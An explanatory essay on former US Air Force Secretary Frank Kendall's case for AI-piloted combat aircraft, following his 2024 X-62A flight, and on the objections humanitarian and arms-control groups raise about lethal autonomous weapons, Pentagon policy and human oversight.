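# Frank Kendall's Case for AI-Piloted Combat Aircraft and Its Humanitarian and Arms-Control Critics

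## Kendall's flight in the X-62A and what he said about weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. Militaries have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and since the 2010s governments have debated whether international law should restrict more capable ones. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, was prominent in that debate. On 2 May 2024 he rode in a fighter jet flown by software, and the Associated Press (AP) reported that he came away willing to let such software decide whether to launch weapons. Humanitarian and arms-control groups oppose giving machines that decision. Kendall has answered them in interviews and in a 2026 book, *Lethal Autonomy*.

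Kendall is an aerospace engineer and former Army officer who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon under President Obama. He has also worked pro bono as a human rights lawyer, so he was familiar with the law of armed conflict, which limits how force is used in war, before he became Air Force secretary.

Kendall and his critics repeatedly refer to a human "in the loop", who must approve each engagement before the weapon fires, and a human "on the loop", who watches and may intervene but whose approval the weapon does not need. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the department first issued it in 2012, covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. A jet that flies itself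 but waits for a person's command to shoot is therefore not an autonomous weapon system, while a much cruder machine that fires on its own at whatever crosses its radar may be one.

### The X-62A and its test flights

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. For years it imitated the handling of other aircraft. An upgrade finished in 2022 added computing power and new software that let engineers load an AI agent (here, a program that responds to the tactical situation and flies the aircraft) and test it in flight. The agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research.

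According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers first loaded their software into the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew it several times over several days. Less than three years earlier, ACE algorithms had flown only simulated F-16s. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

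In the last of those months, AI flew an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range, the kind of fight pilots call a dogfight. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. The testers started with defensive set-ups, moved to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In a Pentagon video quoted by DefenseScoop, an officer of the school said that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined speed. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to take back control during the dogfights. The Pentagon did not disclose who won.

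Kendall's own flight followed eight months later. Copp (2024) reported it for AP in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*. The Air Force had allowed AP and NBC to watch on condition that neither published until the flight was over. In about an hour, the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles per hour, pulled five times the force of gravity and passed within 1,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16. Kendall sat in the front seat with a safety pilot behind him. Hatch and Kozaitis wrote in the Air Force's official account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, that neither man touched the controls during several of the test runs. According to a second official version, neither touched them during the entire flight. Kendall started the automation with a button on his stick, and he told an audience on 8 May that he and the crew had gone through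 "about 10 or a dozen different situations" in this way.

Shield AI supplied the agent. Easley (2024), in *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall*, traced it to a program that beat its rivals in a 2020 DARPA contest of simulated dogfights. Its makers trained it by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers then fly the trained program, feed the flight data back into the simulator and train it again.

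The agent only had to work out where the opponent was, what the opponent was doing and how to position its own jet for a safe and effective shot with a gun or a short-range missile. Brett Darcey, Shield AI's head of product, told Easley that the company had not even built it to fly from one point to another. Nobody fired a live round. The test team had arranged the opponent beforehand, so the agent did not have to establish whether the other aircraft was hostile or who else a missile might hit. The Pentagon said the ACE team had trained and tested agents on rules about weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, but those rules govern when to shoot at a known adversary. The flight was good evidence that software can fly a dogfight, but it had little bearing on whether software can judge which targets it ought to attack.

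Kendall was measured about how well the AI flew. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), he describes "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience, says the automation would have done better against a less experienced one, and calls the technology "not quite ready yet". Copp reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. Because the September 2023 results are undisclosed, outsiders have had to take both statements largely on trust.

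### What he said, in order

Kendall had made his views on weapons public before he flew in the X-62A. In *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits*, a New York Times article of 21 November 2023, Lipton (2023) reported Air Force generals as saying that a human would have to approve lethal action, at least at first. In a separate interview, Kendall said, in Lipton's paraphrase, that the machines would eventually need the power to kill on their own, while humans oversee their deployment. Making individual decisions or not making them, he said, "is the difference between winning and losing". He did not expect America's opponents to limit their machines, and said "it would give them a huge advantage if we put that limitation on ourselves".

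Kendall explained his reasoning on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defence officials, politicians and executives in California. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that he called time the critical parameter on the battlefield and said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He added that humans could supervise, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose". According to DefenseScoop, he said DARPA had just briefed him on trials of crewed against uncrewed fighters in which the AI won routinely, "with the way they structured the test". He said the best pilot alive needs a few tenths of a second to act, while the AI needs a microsecond. Taken literally, those figures make the AI hundreds of thousands of times faster, but they don't establish whether reaction time decides a real engagement.

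At the same forum, Kendall said, "You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people." He described the challenge as finding out how to hold people accountable for what AI does, rather than limiting what the military can do with it. By the end of 2023, he had also rejected human approval of each shot because he thought it was a losing way to fight.

The remark that drew most attention came after the May flight, and AP reported it only in paraphrase. Copp wrote that the flight had convinced Kendall he could let "this still-learning AI" decide whether to launch weapons. The text of AP's video, which the broadcaster TEGNA carried, says more loosely that he would trust the AI "to fire weapons". The two versions leave some doubt about whether he meant that the AI could decide to fire or only that it could fire on a human's order. AP quoted him directly on national security: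 "It's a security risk not to have it." He added that the technology had by now become a necessity. AP also paraphrased him as saying that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used.

None of Kendall's quotes in the Air Force's accounts of the flight, or in the trade press that covered his speech on 8 May, match the AP line. He told the Air Force's writers that a divide was coming between air forces that adopt the technology and those that "fall victim to those who do". In the speech, which Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* also covered, he said that once machines can do these jobs better than people, "the machines are going to do the job". He promised that the United States would follow the rules of armed conflict, admitted "We won't always be perfect about that", and said the people who create, test and use the machines remain responsible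 for them.

The paraphrase is still believable, since it goes no further than what he had told the Times six months before. But it includes no conditions, so a reader cannot tell what targets he had in mind, how much more testing he would want, or what the promised oversight would consist of. "Oversight" would include a human on the loop, and might also include a commander who sets the rules before take-off and then has no contact with the aircraft.

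### The aircraft he wanted to buy

Kendall was also arguing for the Air Force to buy armed uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and are directed by the fighters' pilots. The plan is called the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, and he has said that the success of ACE helped persuade him to go ahead with it.

His reasons began with the state of the fleet. *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites findings that by 2022 the Air Force had shrunk to less than half its 1990 size and that about four-fifths of its fighters had exceeded their design lives. Replacements were slow and very expensive. Kendall said in 2023 that each of the next crewed fighters would cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars. In 2021 the general in charge of the service's combat aircraft warned that the existing force would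 not succeed in plausible wars with China over Taiwan. Uncrewed jets need no life support, cockpit displays or ejection seats, so the Air Force hoped to buy many more of them for the same money. It asked for $8.9 billion for them over five years in its 2025 budget request.

Having many aircraft also permits different tactics. Kendall told AP that commanders could place the aircraft "where some of them were intentionally sacrificed" to draw fire or find the enemy. He expected CCAs to fight mostly at long range, with sensors and far-reaching missiles, so the dogfights over Edwards are limited evidence of how they would perform. Long-range combat depends a good deal on identifying distant contacts correctly, which the X-62A flights did not test.

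The programme has since moved from prototypes to production. Anduril, one of the two companies the Air Force chose in April 2024, began flight tests of its YFQ-44A in October 2025 (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and its competitor General Atomics, and contracted for the mission autonomy software at the same time (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Anduril's first Ohio-built jet had left the production line by the end of July (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September the Air Force raised its target to at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). In October General Atomics took on a Boeing subsidiary to help it build faster.

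Work on AI in crewed fighters has also continued. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that were flying with autonomy software in July 2026, with a pilot aboard who commands the take-off and can override the software.

### What Pentagon policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, governs whether a CCA may fire without human approval; buying autonomy software does not settle the question. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Its central rule, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text does not specify what level is appropriate or when the human must exercise that judgment.

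Much of the rest concerns testing and limits. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

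Senior officials must also approve a new autonomous weapon system twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval requires the agreement of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment restarts the process.

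Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves. Supervised systems are also exempt if they defend bases and crewed vehicles by striking materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) during attacks too fast or too numerous for humans to handle, or if they defend deployed drones against materiel targets. A CCA whose pilot approves every shot would therefore not need the review, but one able to hunt enemy aircraft on its own would. The wording of the drone-defence exemption might also cover a supervised CCA that shoots down missiles aimed at itself or at another drone.

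The directive does not require a human to approve each strike. Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) points out that Pentagon policy has never contained such a rule, despite a common belief that it does, and that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have long had fully automatic modes. So Kendall was not asking for an exception to American policy when he said that a human in the loop would lose. Outsiders can do little to check how the Pentagon applies the policy, because officials decline to say which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

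On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the memorandum requires a review every year after that. In June, soon after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over force. Testing and human judgement are the two main safeguards in the 2023 text.

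## What humanitarian and arms-control groups object to

Humanitarian and arms-control groups had developed their objections to autonomous weapons years before Kendall flew in the X-62A, and few have responded to him by name. Most of their arguments concern autonomous weapons in general, so how well they apply to an AI-piloted jet depends heavily on what it is shooting at.

### Who was responding to Kendall

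Copp's report for AP describes opposition from unnamed "arms control experts and humanitarian groups" and quotes one organisation, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict. Both quoted sentences come, with small changes of wording, from *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer by ICRC policy adviser Davison, and were not about Kendall. The explainer is undated, but it ends with a link to a film that appears to be the ICRC's *What are the dangers of autonomous weapons?* (2022), so Davison may have written it around then.

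On 12 May 2021 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, publicly backed new binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021). In its position that month, reprinted in ICRC (2022), the ICRC already objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". It seems to include combat aircraft among these weapons, because its web page *Autonomous weapons* repeats part of the warning that AP quoted, beside a photograph of the X-47B, an uncrewed combat jet that the US Navy tested.

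The clearest case of a group challenging Kendall himself came before the flight, in *A.I. Joe*, a February 2024 report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen. Weissman and Wooten (2024) cite his New York Times interview as a sign that officials now ask when the United States will deploy autonomous weapons rather than whether it should. They call such weapons immoral and dangerous.

In 2020, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, objected when the Air Force let an AI system control the radar of a U-2 spy plane with no pilot override, as Fortune (2020) reported. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch criticised the Air Force's AI drones in 2023. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, do not appear to have published replies to Kendall's remarks of May 2024.

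### The moral objection

Wareham was referring to programmes such as the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed jet designed to find targets and attack them once a human approves. "You're stepping over a moral line by outsourcing killing to machines", she says in Scholastic Upfront's *Will A.I. Fight Our Battles?*, a version of Lipton's reporting for students. Human approval would seem to meet her objection, but when Lipton asked whether Air Force drones might one day strike without it, a Pentagon spokeswoman called the question too hypothetical to answer.

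Human Rights Watch (2022) objects that machines cannot appreciate the value of human life or respect human dignity. Davison adds that soldiers remain moral agents even in wars where killing has become normal, and that taking the decision to kill away from them dehumanises everyone involved. Weissman and Wooten expect commanders to find killing easier when a machine's choice looks impartial and people think less about the victim.

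Some writers reject the premise that machines are unacceptable because they are not human. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds it behind nearly every critique. He disputes, for example, the claim that killing is acceptable only if the combatant suffers psychologically and risks his own life. Thomas Hammes, a retired Marine officer at the Pentagon's National Defense University, holds that a death is the same whichever kind of weapon causes it. He thinks it far worse to send citizens to war without the weapons to win.

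The moral objection applies just as much when no civilians are nearby, such as over open ocean. If a CCA selected a crewed fighter as a target and shot it down, it would kill a pilot whom no human had specifically decided to kill. The objection does not apply if the target is another drone or a missile.

But human approval achieves less in long-range air combat than the critics suggest. A pilot who approves a shot at a distant radar contact sees a symbol on a display and has little chance to recognise a fellow human being. Someone watching a street through a camera may notice a reason to hold fire, using the kind of common sense that Weissman and Wooten fear losing. The moral case for human approval is therefore stronger for strikes on ground targets.

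A supporter of a ban can accept that some machine choices matter less than others. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow says it is hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tank from a tractor, but easier to see something wrong with a general-purpose AI picking targets. A CCA that could attack only enemy fighters would choose from about as narrow a range of targets as the mine does, though it could operate over a much larger area.

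### The legal objection

The legal case rests mainly on two rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the former. A pilot applies it when he checks that a radar contact is an enemy fighter and not an airliner. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A pilot about to shoot down an enemy bomber over a crowded city would have to weigh the value of destroying it against the people its wreckage might kill. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch appealed to both rules in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, where she criticised the defence secretary's emphasis on "maximum lethality".

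The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. The law places its duties on people, so that person must be satisfied beforehand that any strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if the user strictly limits the weapon's targets and the surroundings in which it is used.

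A target's legal status can also change while the weapon is active. A hotel becomes a military target when troops move in, and may stop being one when they leave. A soldier's status can change within seconds if he surrenders or is wounded, and a sensor may not reliably distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to raise it.

Air combat is one of the easier cases for autonomous weapons by the ICRC's reasoning. The organisation counts fighter jets, warships, tanks and military radars as military objectives "by nature", because their contribution to the enemy's war effort varies little with circumstances. Distinction mostly requires a weapon that targets fighters to identify the aircraft correctly. Proportionality will seldom be a problem over open sea, but it could be one over a city or near an airliner.

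Ground attack is much harder, and planners intend uncrewed aircraft for that as well as for dogfights. Copp described future war scenarios in which swarms of them attack enemy defences first, to clear the way for crewed jets. An air-defence radar is as clearly military as a fighter, but it may stand beside a block of flats. Trucks are a harder case, because a weapon searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could hit similar ones carrying civilians away from the fighting.

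Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, replies that commanders would already have decided to use force and obtained legal clearance before launching such a weapon. Washington Post reporter Duncan (2026) writes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that Horowitz also says critics overlook the automated defences militaries already use. His point about legal clearance is fair where conditions hardly change between launch and strike, but it is weaker for a jet that spends an hour searching for vehicles in a populated area, because civilians can arrive after the legal review.

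### Reliability and the claim of greater precision

Wareham told UN News in 2025 that "it's very easy for machines to mistake human targets" (Lennon, *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate 'killer robots'*). She said that software might take a wheelchair for a weapon, and that facial recognition works badly on some skin tones. Weissman and Wooten worry more about situations that nobody anticipated. They cite a driverless car that drove into wet concrete in San Francisco, and argue that no test can reproduce a battlefield.

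Scholastic Upfront reported that in one early Air Force test the Valkyrie went into a series of unexpected rolls, and that a test pilot flying beside it watched for differences between its simulated and actual behaviour. Enemies will also try to cause mistakes, for instance by disguising their aircraft from the software.

The risk of a mistake depends a good deal on the sensor. Security analyst Zak Kallenborn says in Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* that weapons can recognise powerful radar signals fairly reliably by comparing them with a library of known signals, and that a child in the street would not be carrying a military radar. He considers cameras much more prone to error. Researchers have made image-recognition software confuse an aircraft with a dog by slightly altering a picture.

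Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar distinction between air and ground in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but opposes them in close combat, where enemies hide among civilians. The reliability objection is therefore weaker for air-to-air combat, but it still applies because friendly aircraft and airliners use the same sky.

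American officials reply that automation can reduce mistakes. Duncan reports that at UN talks in 2026, a US official said AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate" and called human judgement in war "often flawed, even when legally compliant". According to Lipton, an earlier US delegation told the UN that smart weapons using autonomous functions "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians".

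Examples of human error are easy to find. In August 2021 an American drone under human control killed ten civilians in Afghanistan, seven of them children. Ramos describes authorising fire on the wrong position in Afghanistan in 2009, after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gunners had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

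These failures do not show that an autonomous weapon would have done better. The American claim about smart weapons covers both choosing the right target and hitting it accurately, which are different tasks. A guided bomb can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill the wrong people. Weissman and Wooten blame many civilian deaths from US drones on bad intelligence rather than misfires, and an autonomous weapon that relied on the same intelligence could repeat the error.

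Neither side has much battlefield evidence. Scientific American reported in April 2024 that militaries do not release data on how well AI weapons perform. When British parliamentarians asked in 2023, a senior officer told them only that the armed forces were comparing autonomous systems with conventional ones. Supporters can point out that software has beaten experts in annual image-recognition tests for almost a decade, but those results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. Critics rely heavily on evidence from driverless cars and facial recognition, which is also indirect.

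Israel has used its Lavender system in wartime to rate how likely residents of Gaza are to be militants. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) summarises reporting by +972 Magazine that a check of a sample found the system wrong in 10 per cent of cases. That error rate is alarming for a tool that identifies people to kill. Lavender is not an exact comparison with AI-piloted aircraft, however, because it produces lists of targets for the military and does not fire weapons.

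The second is a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. News reports called it self-directed. Sparrow told Jacobin he was not sure it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas tanks as the target and sent it towards a particular filling station. If he is right, the drone probably found the kind of object its operators wanted, and the deaths suggest a reckless human choice more than faulty target recognition.

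### Escalation

The fourth objection is that autonomous weapons may make wars more likely to start and spread. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that these weapons may "lower the threshold for engaging in conflicts" by making force seem less risky, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Stop Killer Robots makes the same argument. A government that need not fear for its own pilots may be quicker to send aircraft into a dispute.

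Fighting may also be harder to stop. Maurer warned in an ICRC statement that people might lack the time or means to switch a weapon off. Weissman and Wooten are particularly worried about swarms, whose members could react to one another in ways that humans don't foresee or understand at the time. They also think an arms race is nearly certain.

This objection is at least as serious in the air as on the ground, because it depends little on whether civilians are present. In a crisis over Taiwan, Kendall's idea of sacrificing uncrewed aircraft to draw fire could provoke the first shots before either government had decided to fight. If both sides' aircraft could fire without human approval, several more exchanges might follow before a leader learned of the first. Strikes on another country's territory would be even more provocative.

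The critics' argument that autonomy makes wars harder to stop is stronger than their argument that it makes them easier to start. Remotely piloted drones already keep their operators out of danger, so autonomy adds little to the temptation to start a fight. But it does make a fight harder to stop, because it removes an operator who can cease fire when ordered. Uncrewed aircraft may also reduce the risk of war, since losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a pilot would, and Pentagon officials expect a more lethal and unpredictable Air Force to deter enemies. The critics are reasoning from incentives and cannot point to a war that autonomous weapons started.

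### Which weapons the critics would ban

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: unpredictable weapons, whose effects their operators cannot adequately anticipate, and anti-personnel weapons, which target people directly. Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, named both in August 2026 and repeated that the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, as Larson (2026) reported for AFP in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. Larson also reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

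The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Forces could use them only against objects that are military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, with limits on the area, duration and number of attacks. As far as feasible, a human would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

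These rules would cover a CCA that selected and attacked enemy fighters by itself, but not one whose pilot approves every shot, which is also outside the Pentagon's definition. The ICRC classes fighter jets as objects, even though people fly them, so the anti-personnel ban would probably not apply to a CCA that attacked them by itself, and it would only face restrictions.

Machine learning makes that less certain. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate it among those likely to be unpredictable, and Davison suggests that the ban should perhaps cover weapons controlled by machine learning "in general". A ban that broad would outlaw a CCA that let an agent like Shield AI's control its weapons. A narrower ban, on software that keeps learning after launch, might allow it, because Shield AI's engineers retrain their agent between flights. A designer could also use learned software only to manoeuvre,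 and have the aircraft pick its targets from a fixed library of radar signatures. That design would be more likely to be allowed, because the ICRC's definition is based on how a weapon selects and attacks targets.

Under the ICRC's rules, the same CCA could autonomously attack a radar or a tank on the ground if no civilians were in the area. The rules would bar it from autonomously targeting a requisitioned truck, an occupied hotel or soldiers on foot.

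Public Citizen wants the United States to pledge not to develop or deploy autonomous weapons at all, which would rule out even a CCA that attacked only fighter aircraft. Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty, as does Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations that it helped to found. Their main test is meaningful human control, which requires a human to have enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force. A pilot who approved every shot might still lack that control if he had no time to assess the targets.

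Human Rights Watch has made similar arguments about Directive 3000.09. Weissman and Wooten report that the group and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called the 2023 version "serious" but criticised it for dropping the word "control" from some passages. The two organisations also objected that officials can waive the senior review of a new weapon when they see an urgent military need. The Pentagon has declined to say whether it has ever waived a review.

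## Kendall's replies on speed, supervision and accountability

Kendall's main answer to his critics is that human approval takes time a pilot may not have. He adds that China will not wait for it, and that the law can hold people responsible for what their machines do. He has promised that humans will stay in charge, which is hard to reconcile with some of his remarks about combat.

### Speed

Kendall believes an air force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Closing speeds support his view at the distances the X-62A flew. Two jets flying head-on at 550 miles per hour each close at about 1,600 feet per second, so they cover 1,000 feet in roughly 0.6 seconds. Kendall says the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, which would take up about half of that time, not counting any time spent considering whether to fire.

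The table repeats the calculation for longer distances. The last column is based on the assumption that a pilot needs ten seconds to check a radar contact and approve a shot.

| Distance between the jets | Time until they meet | Ten-second checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 0.6 seconds | None |
| 1 mile | 3 seconds | None |
| 5 miles | 16 seconds | One |
| 20 miles | 65 seconds | Six |

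Kendall expected CCAs to fight mostly at long range, so the bottom row is closest to the combat he was buying them for. Three-tenths of a second is less than half a per cent of the 65 seconds available there. A pilot would have time to look at the target, and a rule requiring approval would be much less of a handicap than in a dogfight.

These sums leave out missile flight time, so the real deadline is shorter. A missile averaging an illustrative 2,000 miles per hour would hit an oncoming jet 20 miles away in about 28 seconds. If a pilot takes ten seconds to approve a shot, the enemy also comes three miles closer, and the pilot may fire second. That could decide a fight between evenly matched aircraft that detect each other at the same moment. A better radar would usually matter more, because a jet that detects its opponent from 20 miles farther away gains over a minute.

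Kendall's argument is stronger when one pilot manages several drones. He envisaged up to five flying with each fighter, according to Enemark's article on the ethics of such teams, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*. If all five found a target at once, the checks would take 50 of the 65 seconds, and the pilot would also have to fly the fighter during that time.

Jamming also supports Kendall's case, because a drone that needs permission to fire cannot attack once the enemy cuts its link to the pilot. Lipton reported that heavy jamming in Ukraine had already hastened the shift to autonomy. Enemark notes that signals from a nearby fighter are harder to disrupt than those from a distant operator, so the CCA arrangement reduces the problem but does not remove it.

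A pilot could save time by approving an entire enemy formation at long range and letting the aircraft time each shot. A human would still have picked the targets. Kendall leaves out this option when he contrasts making individual decisions with not making them.

Kendall's case is hardest to dispute for defence against incoming missiles, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon official, note that since the 1980s American forces have had defences that react faster than any human.

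### Supervision

Kendall promised that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, but five months earlier, at the Reagan forum, he had warned that a supervisor who tried to intervene would lose. If a supervisor cannot usefully intervene, the oversight Kendall promised may be limited to what a commander decides before take-off about the mission, the area, the permitted targets and the time limit.

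Some military writers think that could be enough. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that commanders remain responsible when they authorise a system to attack specified kinds of target within set limits, because they have delegated only the execution. But Filler also requires commanders to be able to foresee what the weapon will do, and rules out systems that nobody reliably understands in the conditions where they will fight. An agent like Shield AI's may not meet these requirements, because nobody wrote its tactics directly.

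When there is time, oversight can include more than advance planning. At 20 miles, a supervisor could veto a bad target, and between fights they could call the aircraft home or withdraw its permission to fire. Kendall had also talked at the forum about trials pitting crewed fighters against uncrewed ones, so he may have meant only that intervening is futile in close combat, though he did not say so.

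People do not always use the time they have well. Enemark draws on research into "automation bias", the tendency to overrate a machine's output and ignore information that contradicts it. He thinks this bias probably explains some incidents in which Patriot batteries attacked friendly aircraft after operators failed to override a false identification. Crews of some existing weapons already feel that the machine outpaces them. A director of Boeing's drone wingman programme has acknowledged that data from the drones could overload the supervising pilot. Enemark warns that a rushed pilot might not notice a civilian aircraft on a list of supposed threats.

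This research comes from other settings, such as air defence, so it does not settle how well a pilot would supervise CCAs. It does weaken both Kendall's promise of oversight and the critics' preferred remedy, since a hurried pilot can approve a bad target as easily as fail to veto one. The important difference is that, if the pilot does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. An overloaded pilot is therefore a greater danger to an airliner when on the loop and to his own side when in it.

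Some militaries have considered brain-computer interfaces to help supervisors keep up. Enemark opposes the idea, partly because he thinks it would diminish the pilot's moral agency.

### Adversaries

Kendall does not expect America's opponents to accept the limits his critics want. "Our adversaries won't be bothered by this at all", he told Breaking Defense in July 2024, in an interview where he named China as his main concern. He predicted that adversaries would field weapons without regard to collateral damage and relax their constraints further as the fighting became more stressful.

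Thomas Hammes, the retired Marine officer, goes further. He told Lipton that democracies have a "moral imperative" to build and use autonomous weapons, because fighting a major conventional war without them would mean many military and civilian deaths and perhaps defeat. Filler makes the related argument that a commander who rejects a more precise machine in favour of a slower, less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm. Both arguments depend on the machines working better than people do, and there is little battlefield evidence of that.

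Critics reply that this reasoning drives an arms race, and Kendall's own account supports them. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book, he recalls officials from several liberal democracies saying publicly that they would pursue the technology because they feared that less principled nations would. Chinese planners could reach the same conclusion when an American Air Force secretary says that a human in the loop will lose.

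The race may harm testing most. Filler expects competitive pressure to push militaries into fielding systems before they understand the systems' limits. There are signs of that attitude in Washington. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

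Kendall may be right about China, but in his public remarks he makes a prediction without giving evidence of the rules its forces follow. Even if China did drop human approval, its advantage would depend on how much the delay for approval matters, which is a lot in a dogfight and much less at 20 miles. Kendall's argument about adversaries is a good reason to develop AI pilots and learn how to fight them, but a weaker reason to remove human approval from every kind of mission, since an air force can build and test the software while still requiring a pilot's consent to fire.

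### Accountability

In the July 2024 interview, Kendall said the United States knew the rules of armed conflict and that he thought it knew how to impose them on its systems. He saw the unsolved problem as "who do you hold accountable", and named as candidates the weapon's user, its designer, its tester and someone in the chain of command.

In his book, Kendall goes further and proposes a legal duty to ensure that autonomous weapons obey the law of armed conflict. The duty would fall on the people who design, test, buy, field and operate the weapons, and on political leaders. In some cases he would allow strict liability, under which a court can hold someone liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He suggests that a designated official and organisation should test and certify compliance, much as officials certify that an aircraft is airworthy. He treats today's standard on civilian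 deaths as the minimum and asks whether machines that decide to kill should meet a stricter one than people do.

These proposals respond to what Human Rights Watch calls the "accountability gap". The group argues that a machine cannot commit a crime or be punished for one. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did nothing, but that rule is hard to apply to software whose behaviour he could not foresee. Victims who sue the manufacturer may face legal immunities and have trouble proving what went wrong.

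Horowitz told Duncan that autonomy shifts the final point at which a person is responsible, but that under Pentagon policy "human responsibility never goes away". Filler likewise blames any gap in responsibility on institutions' choices, and compares the commander to a Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep.

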